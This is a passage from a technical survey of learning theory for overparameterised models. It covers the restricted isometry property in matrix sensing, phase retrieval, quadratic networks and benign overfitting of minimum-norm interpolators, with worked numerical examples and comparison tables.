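The sample size is of order κ⁶μ⁴dr⁹ up to logarithms, and neither the sample size nor the error depends on R. A smaller α reduces the error but requires a somewhat higher sampling rate. When R = r and α is small enough, training converges exactly to M*. Consistent with these results, a higher sampling rate and a smaller initialisation improved the final accuracy in simulations with d = 100 and r = 3 when R > r, but made no difference when R = r.

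Ma and Fattahi reuse the split of U into signal and error parts from the original matrix-sensing proof. They too need 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) to be close to Q = UUᵀ − M* in spectral norm, but without the RIP this holds only when Q is spread out. Take orthonormal bases for the signal subspace and for the column space of M*, and let b be the largest squared row length in either. Apart from a small term due to the error part, the deviation is at most of order

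b√(d/p) · ‖Q‖,

where ‖Q‖ is the spectral norm. If b is about μr/d, this is μr/√(pd) times ‖Q‖, which is small once pd is well above μ²r².

Incoherence of M* limits the row lengths of its own basis, but not those of the signal subspace's basis, which changes during training and depends on which entries are observed. To control the l-th row of that basis, Ma and Fattahi compare the real run with a hypothetical one that uses every entry in row l and column l, much as Stöger and Zhu did for Gaussian measurements. Earlier proofs of this kind worked only near M*, because elsewhere the gap between the two runs can grow exponentially. Ma and Fattahi therefore give the hypothetical run the signal strengths of the real one, which form an r × r matrix. This makes the hypothetical run depend slightly on the sample in row l. A union bound over a net of r × r matrices handles this dependence but introduces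 extra powers of r.

Those powers make the theorem very conservative. The simulations succeeded at d = 100, but for r = 3, r⁹ is 19,683, so even ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires more than d² entries until d reaches about 20,000.

Methods that are given the true rank r need far fewer entries. *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* (2017) proved that plain gradient descent from a spectral initialisation recovers the matrix, with a sample size that Ma and Fattahi give as dr³ log³d. The method in *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (2026) needs only order μdr log d · log(dκ) entries. It uses a specially constructed initialisation and Riemannian gradient descent, which keeps every iterate at rank r. It is unknown whether gradient descent with R > r can match this sample size.

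### Why rank-one measurements fail

An optical detector records the intensity of light but not its phase. Phase retrieval is the resulting problem of finding a vector z from the squares ⟨xᵢ, z⟩². Each square equals ⟨xᵢxᵢᵀ, zzᵀ⟩, so phase retrieval is matrix sensing with the rank-one target zzᵀ and measurement matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Neural networks with one hidden layer and quadratic activations lead to the same measurements. If the columns u₁, …, u_R of U are the weights of the hidden units, the output is

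Σⱼ ⟨uⱼ, x⟩² = ‖Uᵀx‖² = ⟨xxᵀ, UUᵀ⟩.

The target has rank r when a network with r hidden units produced the labels, and the search rank R is the number of hidden units in the trained network.

Let the inputs be standard Gaussian vectors. For a fixed symmetric M,

E⟨xxᵀ, M⟩² = 2‖M‖_F² + (trace of M)².

The trace term distorts lengths even with unlimited data. For r ≥ 2, the right-hand side ranges from 2 to 2 + r over matrices of rank at most r and Frobenius norm 1. Even the best rescaling therefore gives a restricted isometry constant of r/(r + 4), which is 0.71 for r = 10.

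Limited data cause a much larger distortion. McRae (2026), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, demonstrates it with the matrix M = x₁x₁ᵀ/‖x₁‖², which has rank 1 and Frobenius norm 1. Its first measurement is ‖x₁‖², which is about d. Hence

‖𝒜(M)‖² ≥ ‖x₁‖⁴/n ≈ d²/n.

A rank-one matrix of norm 1 chosen before the measurements are drawn has a measured squared length of only about 3. The upper bound in the RIP therefore fails until n is of order d². For d = 100, the rescaled constant of order 1 can't fall below 0.1 without at least about 15,000 measurements, although a symmetric matrix has only 5,050 independent entries. This calculation contradicts Ma and Fattahi, who list phase retrieval among the problems that have the RIP.

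### Absolute values instead of squares

The distortion comes from squaring one very large measurement. That measurement contributes only about d/n to the average absolute measurement, (1/n)Σ|⟨Aᵢ, M⟩|. For d = 100 and n = 2,000, this contribution is 0.05, compared with 5 to the average square.

Cai and Zhang studied measurements βᵀMγ with independent Gaussian vectors β and γ, which also lack the RIP until n is of order d². When n is only of order dr, the average absolute measurement still lies between two fixed multiples of ‖M‖_F for all rank-r matrices at once, which is enough for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover every such matrix. These rank-one measurements also need less storage. They estimate that Gaussian measurement matrices for a 10,000 × 10,000 target of rank 10 fill at least 45 terabytes. Storing β and γ instead takes about 9 gigabytes.

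In *Exact and Stable Covariance Estimation from Quadratic Sampling via Convex Programming* (2013), Chen, Chi and Goldsmith consider measurement matrices of the form xxᵀ. They first subtract the measurements in pairs, which removes the trace term because the difference x₁x₁ᵀ − x₂x₂ᵀ has mean zero. They then prove that order dr measurements suffice for trace minimisation.

These guarantees are for convex methods. Gradient descent on a factor minimises a squared loss, for which large measurements remain a problem. *Low solution rank of the matrix LASSO under RIP with consequences for rank-constrained algorithms* (2024) notes that its results on factorised algorithms depend critically on the ordinary RIP.

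### Training a quadratic network

Li, Ma and Zhang changed gradient descent in two ways to extend their matrix-sensing theorem to quadratic networks. They dropped from the loss any example whose current prediction ‖Uᵀx‖² exceeds a threshold of order log d. This removes the occasional huge measurements. With Q = UUᵀ − M*, the truncated version of 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) is then close to

2Q + trace(Q) · I

in spectral norm, with an error of at most δ times the nuclear norm of Q. This holds for every symmetric Q once n is of order d/δ², up to logarithms.

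They also had to handle the identity term. Early in training, Q is close to −M*, so the identity term makes every direction grow, including the error directions. If M* has r eigenvalues equal to 1, signal directions grow at rate r + 2 and error directions at rate r. By the time the signal reaches order 1, an error direction that started at α has grown to about α^(2/(r+2)), which is 0.1 for α = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10. The modified algorithm divides U by 1 − η·trace(Q) after each step, which cancels the identity term and changes the step size slightly. This requires the trace of M*, which they assume is known. The average label estimates it, since E⟨xxᵀ, M*⟩ is the trace of M*.

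After these changes, the matrix-sensing proof applies. With order dr⁵κ⁶ examples, up to logarithms, and a small enough α, the generalisation error is at most of order dκα throughout a long window of steps, even though U has d² entries. The power of r is probably too high. The proof sketch uses a δ that is smaller by a factor of r than in matrix sensing, which would seem to require only order dr³κ⁶ examples, and the paper describes its dependence on r as likely loose. It leaves unmodified gradient descent to future work.

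Later work used an explicit penalty instead. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) studies overparameterised quadratic networks whose regularised loss has no bad local minima, and derives an exact formula for the test error at the minimum in high dimensions.

### The lower half is enough

The restricted eigenvalue condition for correlated features kept only the lower bound of the RIP. For rank-one measurements, positive semidefiniteness allows a one-sided bound with no limit on rank.

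Let M be any positive semidefinite candidate. McRae splits the error M − M* into H₁ + H₂, where H₁ has rank of order r and H₂ is positive semidefinite of any rank. Since xᵢᵀH₂xᵢ is never negative, the measurements of H₂ cannot cancel:

‖𝒜(H₂)‖ ≥ (1/n) Σ xᵢᵀH₂xᵢ = ⟨(1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, H₂⟩.

When n is a large enough multiple of d, the average of the xᵢxᵢᵀ is close to the identity, so the right-hand side is close to the trace of H₂, which is at least ‖H₂‖_F. Because H₁ has low rank, on the order of dr measurements can control it. Combining the two bounds is harder, because 𝒜(H₁) and 𝒜(H₂) might partly cancel.

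The result is a lower isometry: for some constant a > 0,

‖𝒜(M − M*)‖² ≥ a‖M − M*‖_F² for every positive semidefinite M.

For a fixed rank-one target M* and Gaussian inputs, order d noiseless measurements are enough to make M* the only matrix of the form UUᵀ that fits them perfectly, however many columns U has. A quadratic network trained on labels from a single hidden unit therefore generalises if it reaches zero training loss, even without implicit bias.

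### From lower isometry to a benign landscape

Whether training reaches zero loss depends on the local minima. McRae considers second-order critical points, where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. All local minima are of this kind. Let M* = zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1, and let L be the spectral norm of 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(M*). At every second-order critical point U of the noiseless loss,

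‖𝒜(UUᵀ − M*)‖² ≤ (2L/(R + 2)) · ‖z − Uc‖²

for every vector c of R numbers. Choose c so that Uc is the projection of z onto the column space of U. The remainder z − Uc is the part of the target that U misses entirely, and its squared length is at most ‖UUᵀ − M*‖_F². The lower isometry then gives

a‖UUᵀ − M*‖_F² ≤ (2L/(R + 2)) · ‖UUᵀ − M*‖_F²,

so UUᵀ must equal M* once R + 2 exceeds 2L/a.

The upper half of the RIP is reduced to a bound on L, which involves only the fixed matrix M*. L is close to 3 when Gaussian data are plentiful, but one example can dominate it when there are fewer measurements. The largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and its measurement matrix has spectral norm about d, so that example alone contributes about 2d log n/n to L. When n is of order d, this contribution is of order log d, and a search rank of order log d compensates for it.

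For R = 1, McRae also uses the trace term and recovers an earlier result that there are no bad local minima with order d log d Gaussian measurements. The theorems for larger R need only order d measurements for a rank-one target, or order dr for rank r. If n is of order d and R is of order log d, U has more entries than there are measurements once d is large enough. The landscape theorems based on the RIP of order R + r did not allow this.

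The rank-one theorem also covers inputs with independent sub-Gaussian entries. If every input entry is +1 or −1, the theorem also requires that no single entry of z be too large, a form of incoherence, because each coordinate vector then gives the label 1 on every example and no method can tell the coordinate vectors apart.

In simulations with d = 50 and few Gaussian measurements, local search from random starts recovered the target in all 100 trials with R = 3 but failed on some of the same problems with smaller R. McRae does not bound the number of steps, and convergence can be slow when R > r.

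### Coded diffraction patterns

Independent Gaussian inputs are a poor model of real optical equipment. In coded diffraction, a random mask modulates the object, and a detector records the intensities of the d Fourier coefficients of the result. All d measurements share one mask, so they are dependent. In September 2026, Cai, Jin and colleagues proved a lower isometry for this model in *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval from Coded Diffraction*.

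They assume a rank-one target fixed before the masks, and independent, bounded mask entries with certain moments. One valid mask blocks each pixel with probability 1/2 and otherwise multiplies it by √2 times 1, −1, i or −i. With about log d masks, or d log d measurements, with high probability

‖𝒜(M − M*)‖² ≥ (c/log⁴(2d)) · ‖M − M*‖_F² for every positive semidefinite M.

This is consistent with the counting argument for the RIP, because the bound is one-sided and covers only differences between a positive semidefinite matrix and one fixed target.

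If the noise has root-mean-square size τ, any positive semidefinite matrix that fits the labels to within τ has an error of at most order τ log²(2d). For noiseless data, McRae's argument shows that the landscape has no bad local minima when R is of order log⁵(2d). The table compares the landscape theorems for noiseless data, all of which conclude that UUᵀ = M* at every second-order critical point.

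| Theorem | Target | Measurements | Order of n | Order of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | Rank 1 | Gaussian | d log d | R = 1 |
| McRae | Rank 1 | Sub-Gaussian | d | log d |
| McRae | Rank r | Gaussian | dr | κ(r + log d) |
| Cai and colleagues | Rank 1 | Coded diffraction | d log d | log⁵d |

Even without the constant factor, log⁵(2d) exceeds d until d reaches about half a million. For smaller problems, the theorem therefore offers no advantage over setting R = d, where every local minimum is global for any design. Images can have more than half a million pixels, but the constant may raise the threshold considerably.

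### Nonlinear networks

The output of a quadratic network is still linear in M = UUᵀ, but most activations allow no such change of variables. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs max(0, ⟨u, x⟩), which is linear in u only while ⟨u, x⟩ keeps its sign.

The proofs for gradient descent then lose the step that replaces 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(Q) with Q. That step needs residuals that are a linear function of the error Q, through an operator 𝒜 fixed before training. For a general network with parameters θ, the gradient is proportional to

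J(θ)ᵀ(f(θ) − y),

where f(θ) lists the n outputs and J(θ) contains their derivatives. J changes as training changes θ, and the residual f(θ) − y is not a fixed linear function of any low-rank error. An isometry bound at the starting point says nothing about the later steps, unless the weights barely move.

More data do not restore the missing step. Suppose a very small ReLU unit in direction û learns from a single true unit u* of length 1 at right angles to it. With unlimited Gaussian data, a linear unit would receive a push proportional to u*. The ReLU unit receives one proportional to

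0.25u* + 0.16û,

and the coefficients change as û turns.

Treating the network as a sparse combination of all possible hidden units gives a fixed linear operator with infinitely many columns, one for each unit. But two units with nearly the same weights have nearly identical columns, so δ₂ is at least 1.

Ma and colleagues propose more general conditions that do not involve a sensing operator. Gradient steps that start in a low-dimensional region must stay in it, training must start near that region, and any small component outside it must grow slowly enough. They prove that overparameterised matrix sensing satisfies these conditions. For matrix completion, including a version with binary observations, their evidence is experimental.

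## Models that fit the noise exactly

None of the error bounds for noisy labels discussed so far applies to a model that fits those labels exactly. The lasso and the penalised factor models leave some training error, and the sparse regression theorems assume that gradient descent is stopped early. Some training error is unavoidable when a bound relies on the restricted isometry property (RIP), because a vector sparse enough for the RIP to apply can fit only part of the noise.

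### How much noise a sparse vector can fit

Let ξ be the vector of label noise, with n independent normal entries of variance σ², so that its energy ‖ξ‖² is about nσ². The best least-squares fit to ξ from a fixed set of k columns of X is the projection of ξ onto a k-dimensional space that does not depend on the noise. The energy of this projection, divided by σ², is a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom, so on average the fit removes a fraction k/n of the noise energy.

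A training algorithm can choose its columns after seeing the noise. The tail bound for chi-square variables, with k in place of n, gives for any a > 1

P(the fit removes at least akσ²) ≤ exp(−(k/2)(a − 1 − log a)).

There are at most (ed/k)^k sets of k columns. By the union bound, none of them is likely to remove more than akσ² once a − 1 − log a is slightly above 2 log(ed/k). For large d/k, this makes a about 2 log(d/k), so a k-sparse vector can remove at most a fraction of about

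2k log(d/k)/n

of the noise energy. With n = 500, d = 10,000 and k = 5, the full bound is 23%, with a 1% chance of failure. For Gaussian designs the order is right, because the k columns most correlated with the noise remove about this much. For d × d matrices of rank r, the corresponding fraction is of order dr/n.

The RIP gives the same conclusion if we treat the noise as one more column. The n × (d + 1) matrix with columns X and ξ/σ is also a Gaussian design. Suppose it has the RIP of order k + 1 with constant δ. Applying this to the vector (h, −σ) gives

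‖Xh − ξ‖²/n ≥ (1 − δ)(‖h‖² + σ²) for every k-sparse h.

The left side is the training loss of w* + h, which cannot be zero if δ < 1. The error of an interpolator is therefore never sparse enough for this bound to apply. Fitting Gaussian noise exactly requires an error with at least n non-zero entries, and when d > n the RIP constant of order n + 1 is at least 1 for every design.

### The smallest possible error

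An interpolator can still predict well if its error is dense and small. For isotropic inputs, the best possible interpolator has the shortest h with Xh = ξ, whose squared length is ξᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* uses this formula to bound the test error of every interpolator from below. For Gaussian inputs its expected value is

σ²n/(d − n − 1).

With n = 1,000, this is about σ² for d = 2,000 but 0.001σ² for d = 1,000,000. Extra features help because the fit spreads the noise across them. In the earlier aliasing example, each frequency belongs to a group of d/n indistinguishable frequencies. The minimum-ℓ2-norm fit splits each noise component equally among the frequencies in its group, which divides the sum of the squared coefficients by d/n.

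The same lower bound holds for Gaussian inputs with any invertible covariance, since one can transform them to isotropic ones. However, finding the best interpolator requires knowing w*.

### Benign overfitting and effective rank

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the ordinary minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator predicts almost as well as w*. Their answer depends on the covariance Σ of the inputs, not on sparsity. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be its eigenvalues, which are the variances of the inputs along the principal directions. After removing the m strongest directions, two effective ranks describe the rest:

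aₘ = (Σᵢ>ₘ λᵢ)/λₘ₊₁ and bₘ = (Σᵢ>ₘ λᵢ)²/(Σᵢ>ₘ λᵢ²).

Both ranks are d − m if the d − m remaining eigenvalues are equal, and close to 1 if one of them dominates.

Let m* be the smallest m for which aₘ is at least a certain constant times n. If m* is below a small fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − p the test error is at most a constant times

‖w*‖²λ₁ · max(√(a₀/n), a₀/n, √(log(1/p)/n)) + σ² log(1/p) · (m*/n + n/b_m*).

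The first term measures how much of the signal the interpolator loses. The second measures the error caused by noise, and a matching lower bound shows that m*/n + n/b_m* is the right order for the expected error. If m* is not small compared with n, the expected error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

Overfitting is therefore benign when a₀ and m* are much smaller than n and b_m* is much larger than n. Under these conditions, a few strong directions carry the signal and very many weak ones absorb the noise.

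### A case that works and one that fails

Suppose there are n = 1,000 samples and the features are independent, five with variance 1 and a million with variance 10⁻⁵. Then a₀ = 15, m* = 5 and b₅ = 1,000,000. Before constants, the noise term is σ²(m*/n + n/b₅) = σ²(0.005 + 0.001) = 0.006σ².

A direct calculation shows what happens to the signal. Write w_S for the five strong coefficients and w_N for the weak ones, and suppose that w* uses only the strong features. To fit a residual z exactly, w_N needs a squared norm of at least zᵀ(X_N X_Nᵀ)⁻¹z. The million weak features have a total variance of 10, so X_N X_Nᵀ is close to 10 times the identity. The interpolator therefore chooses w_S to minimise approximately

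‖w_S‖² + ‖y − X_S w_S‖²/10.

This is ridge regression, least squares with an ℓ2 penalty, on the five strong features alone. The penalty shrinks their coefficients by a factor of about 1,000/1,010, which adds only 0.0001‖w*‖² to the test error. The weak features' coefficients fit the noise exactly. Their squared norm is about 100σ², but they add only 0.001σ² to the test error because each weak feature has a variance of 10⁻⁵.

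If a million features have equal variance, with every eigenvalue equal to 1, then m* = 0 and b₀ = 1,000,000, and the noise term is again only 0.001σ². But a₀ is also 1,000,000, far above n. The ridge penalty on any small group of features rises from 10 to about a million, which shrinks true coefficients to 0.1% of their size. As in the noiseless example at the start, the interpolator loses a fraction 1 − n/d = 99.9% of the signal.

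*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) isolates the loss of signal in a model with noiseless labels, one strong direction of variance γ and d weak directions of variance 1. The minimum-norm interpolator predicts well only when n is much larger than d/γ, which agrees with the condition that a₀ be much smaller than n. For γ = 100 and d = 50,000, its test error at n = 500 is still 0.25, compared with 1 for predicting zero. Another combination of the training inputs reaches the same test error with about 15 examples, but it overshoots the training labels. When n is much larger than d/γ² but much smaller than d/γ, every combination of the training inputs that predicts well has a larger training error than predicting zero, so an exact fit can be the wrong aim even without noise.

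There need not be a sharp boundary between the strong and weak directions, but in infinite dimensions the eigenvalues must decay slowly. Bartlett and colleagues show that with eigenvalues proportional to 1/(i log^β(i + 1)), overfitting is benign only for β > 1, and that no other power of i works. In finite dimensions, overfitting can be benign even if the eigenvalues decay exponentially, as long as a little equal variance is added in every direction. This requires d to be much larger than n, and the total added variance to be much smaller than n but not exponentially small.

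### Opposite requirements on the design

The RIP requires nearly equal variance in all sparse directions. The successful example violates this even at order 1, because its features have variances of 1 and 10⁻⁵. Even with the best rescaling of the whole design, its RIP constant approaches 0.99998 as n grows. The isotropic design satisfies the RIP at low order, but the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator fails on it.

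Dividing each feature by its standard deviation turns the first design into the second. The model can still represent the same linear functions, but the perfect fit with the smallest norm changes. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* describes the unequal variances as a strong prior that favours some features. In its aliasing model, the fraction of a true coefficient that survives is the variance of the true feature divided by the total variance of that feature and its aliases. If the true feature has variance 1 and its 999 aliases each have variance 10⁻⁵, 99% of the coefficient survives, compared with 0.1% if all the variances are equal.

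Sparse recovery thus allows any k features to be the relevant ones, whereas benign overfitting needs the signal to lie mostly in the high-variance directions.

### The smallest ℓ1 norm on noisy data

On isotropic designs, minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers sparse signals from noiseless labels. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, determined what happens when the same method fits noisy labels exactly. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the test error is

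σ²/log(d/n),

with a relative correction of order 1/√log(d/n). The theorem requires k to be at most of order n/log⁵(d/n), and d to lie between constant multiples of n log²n and an exponential in a small multiple of n^(1/5). It disproved a conjecture that the error does not vanish at all as n and d grow.

The slow rate follows from the sparsity of the solution. Suppose w* = 0, so the labels are pure noise. Wang and colleagues show that fitting them takes an ℓ1 norm of about σ√(n/(2 log(d/n))). The minimiser has at most n non-zero entries, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its squared ℓ2 norm is at least the squared ℓ1 norm divided by n, or

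σ²/(2 log(d/n)).

This is already half the true error. A dense interpolator avoids the problem by spreading the noise over all d features.

For n = 400, d = 20,000 and σ = 1, the formula gives an error of 0.26. Reducing it ten-fold would take a ratio d/n of about 10¹⁷. For the same values, the lasso's rate for a single relevant feature, σ²(log d)/n, is 0.025 before constants. With d fixed, the lasso's rate falls as n grows, while the interpolator's error rises.

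When the covariance favours benign overfitting, the ℓ1 interpolator can be much worse than the ℓ2 one. *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* (2021) proves a lower bound for all sparse interpolators and uses it to show that minimising the ℓ1 norm can converge exponentially more slowly than minimising the ℓ2 norm, even when the truth is sparse.

Gaussian inputs also turn out to matter. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives conditions under which the minimum-norm interpolator for any norm predicts well on Gaussian data. In September 2026, Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extended such results to independent sub-Gaussian features for every ℓp norm with p > 1. Suppose there are N weak features of variance s² and a small, fixed number of strong ones. For the ℓ2 norm, their condition is

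s²N ≪ n ≪ N,

where ≪ means "much smaller than". In the example above, this reads 10 ≪ 1,000 ≪ 1,000,000.

A counterexample for the ℓ1 norm has one strong feature, equal to ±1, and more than 2n·2ⁿ − 1 weak features, equal to ±s. With so many weak features, nearly every pattern of n signs appears among their columns, and the ℓ1 norm needed to fit a residual depends on the residual's largest entry instead of its overall length. The strong feature's coefficient then follows the most extreme noise values. For a suitable sub-Gaussian noise distribution, the test error is at least σ² log n/9 with probability at least 1/5, so it can grow with more data.

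Gaussian inputs with the same covariance and a similarly large dimension give benign overfitting. The RIP does not explain why the ±s design behaves differently, since some columns in that design must be identical, so the RIP fails at order 2. At ordinary dimensions, the ℓ1 interpolator may be less sensitive to the feature distribution. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with n = 400, the results for ±1 features and for log-normal features both closely matched the Gaussian formula.

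### Separate parameters for signal and noise

A better interpolator for isotropic designs combines the two norms. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* proposes estimating the signal with a sparse method such as the lasso, then fitting the residual exactly with the coefficient vector of smallest ℓ2 norm. The squared error is of order σ²(k log d/n + n/d), close to the best any interpolator can achieve. The table evaluates the formulas for an isotropic Gaussian design with n = 1,000, d = 1,000,000 and k = 5, ignoring unknown constants.

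| Method | Fits the noise exactly | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ2 norm | Yes | 0.999‖w*‖² + 0.001σ² |
| Smallest ℓ1 norm | Yes | 0.145σ² |
| Lasso | No | 0.07σ² |
| Lasso, then smallest ℓ2 norm | Yes | 0.07σ² |

Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Leads to Benign Overfitting for Sparse Linear Regression*, obtained a similar result from a single run of gradient descent. They write

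w = z + Λ(u⊙u − v⊙v),

where Λ is a large fixed number. Training starts with z = 0 and every entry of u and v equal to a tiny α. The vector z behaves like an ordinary linear model, and the factorised part favours sparse solutions.

The entries of u and v grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to Λ, and fit the signal after about log(1/α)/(ηΛ) steps. The entries of z change only additively, and z needs about n/(ηd) steps, up to logarithmic factors, to fit the noise. Choosing Λ much larger than d/n therefore makes the model learn the signal first. Then z fits the noise while keeping a small ℓ2 norm, and the factorised part hardly changes.

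The proof uses both theories. The RIP of order k + 1 controls interference among the sparse coefficients, as in the theorems for early stopping. The noise-fitting part instead relies on the eigenvalues of XXᵀ all being close to d. Zhou and Ge need δ to be at most of order

1/((1 + n/√d) k^(3/2)),

up to logarithms. For Gaussian inputs with n between about k⁴ and √d, again up to logarithms, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while

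‖w − w*‖² ≤ Cσ²k log⁵d/n.

This is the minimax rate apart from powers of log d, and early stopping is unnecessary. However, σ must be bounded, and the prescribed Λ depends on σ, so the user needs to know the noise level.

The logarithms also matter at realistic sizes. With k = 1 and d = n², ignoring constants, the bound is smaller than σ²/log(d/n) only when n exceeds about 3.6 billion. In an experiment with n ≈ 670, d = 50,000, σ = 0.1 and three non-zero coefficients, training reached zero loss and the test error stayed small, much lower than the bound suggests.

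### Other factorised models

Without the extra vector z, a model that fits the noise has the drawbacks of a sparse interpolator. Diagonal linear networks trained to zero loss from a vanishingly small initialisation approach the ℓ1 interpolator, so on isotropic Gaussian data with noisy labels their error is about σ²/log(d/n), not the lasso's rate. In an experiment by Matt and Stöger with noise equal to 3% of the signal, networks of depth 3 or more matched the error of the ℓ1 solution from a practical initialisation size, but networks of depth 2 did not, even with α = 10⁻⁷. Networks of any depth still have the ℓ1 interpolator's sensitivity to noise.

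In matrix sensing, a model whose search rank exceeds the true rank may still be unable to fit the noise. Chen and colleagues (October 2026) trained a model with search rank R = 4 on noisy measurements of a rank-3 matrix, and its error settled at the statistical level set by the noise. Their theorem requires more measurements than the model has parameters, so this result belongs with the RIP guarantees for restricted models.

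A full matrix with more entries than measurements can fit noisy measurements exactly. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* proves benign overfitting for the interpolator with the smallest nuclear norm, under Gaussian measurements. For a d₁ × d₂ target of rank r, the number of measurements n must be much larger than r(d₁ + d₂) but much smaller than d₁d₂, and the theorem also has a third condition that may be unnecessary. The model can therefore fit the noise exactly and still generalise, with isotropic measurements, a low-rank target and no separate parameters for the noise. The theorem covers explicit norm minimisation and does not show that gradient descent on the matrix's factors finds the same solution.

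### Which account applies to which data

The eigenvalues of the input covariance are the first thing to check. If a₀ is much smaller than n and there are enough weak directions, exact fitting need not hurt a signal in the strong directions. Many noisy sensors measuring one quantity produce such data, because their common signal forms a strong direction and their separate errors form the weak ones. If the features have similar variances, are only weakly correlated, and only a few are relevant, the RIP account applies. The safe choice is then to leave the noise unfitted or to fit it with separate dense parameters.

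How well an interpolator predicts depends on the target as well as the covariance. In the earlier design, where every pair of features has correlation 0.5, the covariance has one eigenvalue of about d/2 and d − 1 eigenvalues of 0.5, so a₀ is about 2 and b₁ is d − 1. If the target is the average of all the features, it lies in the direction of the largest eigenvalue, and the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator predicts it well when d is much larger than n.

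If the target is a single feature, half of its variance comes from a component independent of all the other features. That half acts as noise for the interpolator, and its test error stays near 0.5, out of a total variance of 1, even when the labels are noiseless. The lasso predicts this target well because the design satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition.
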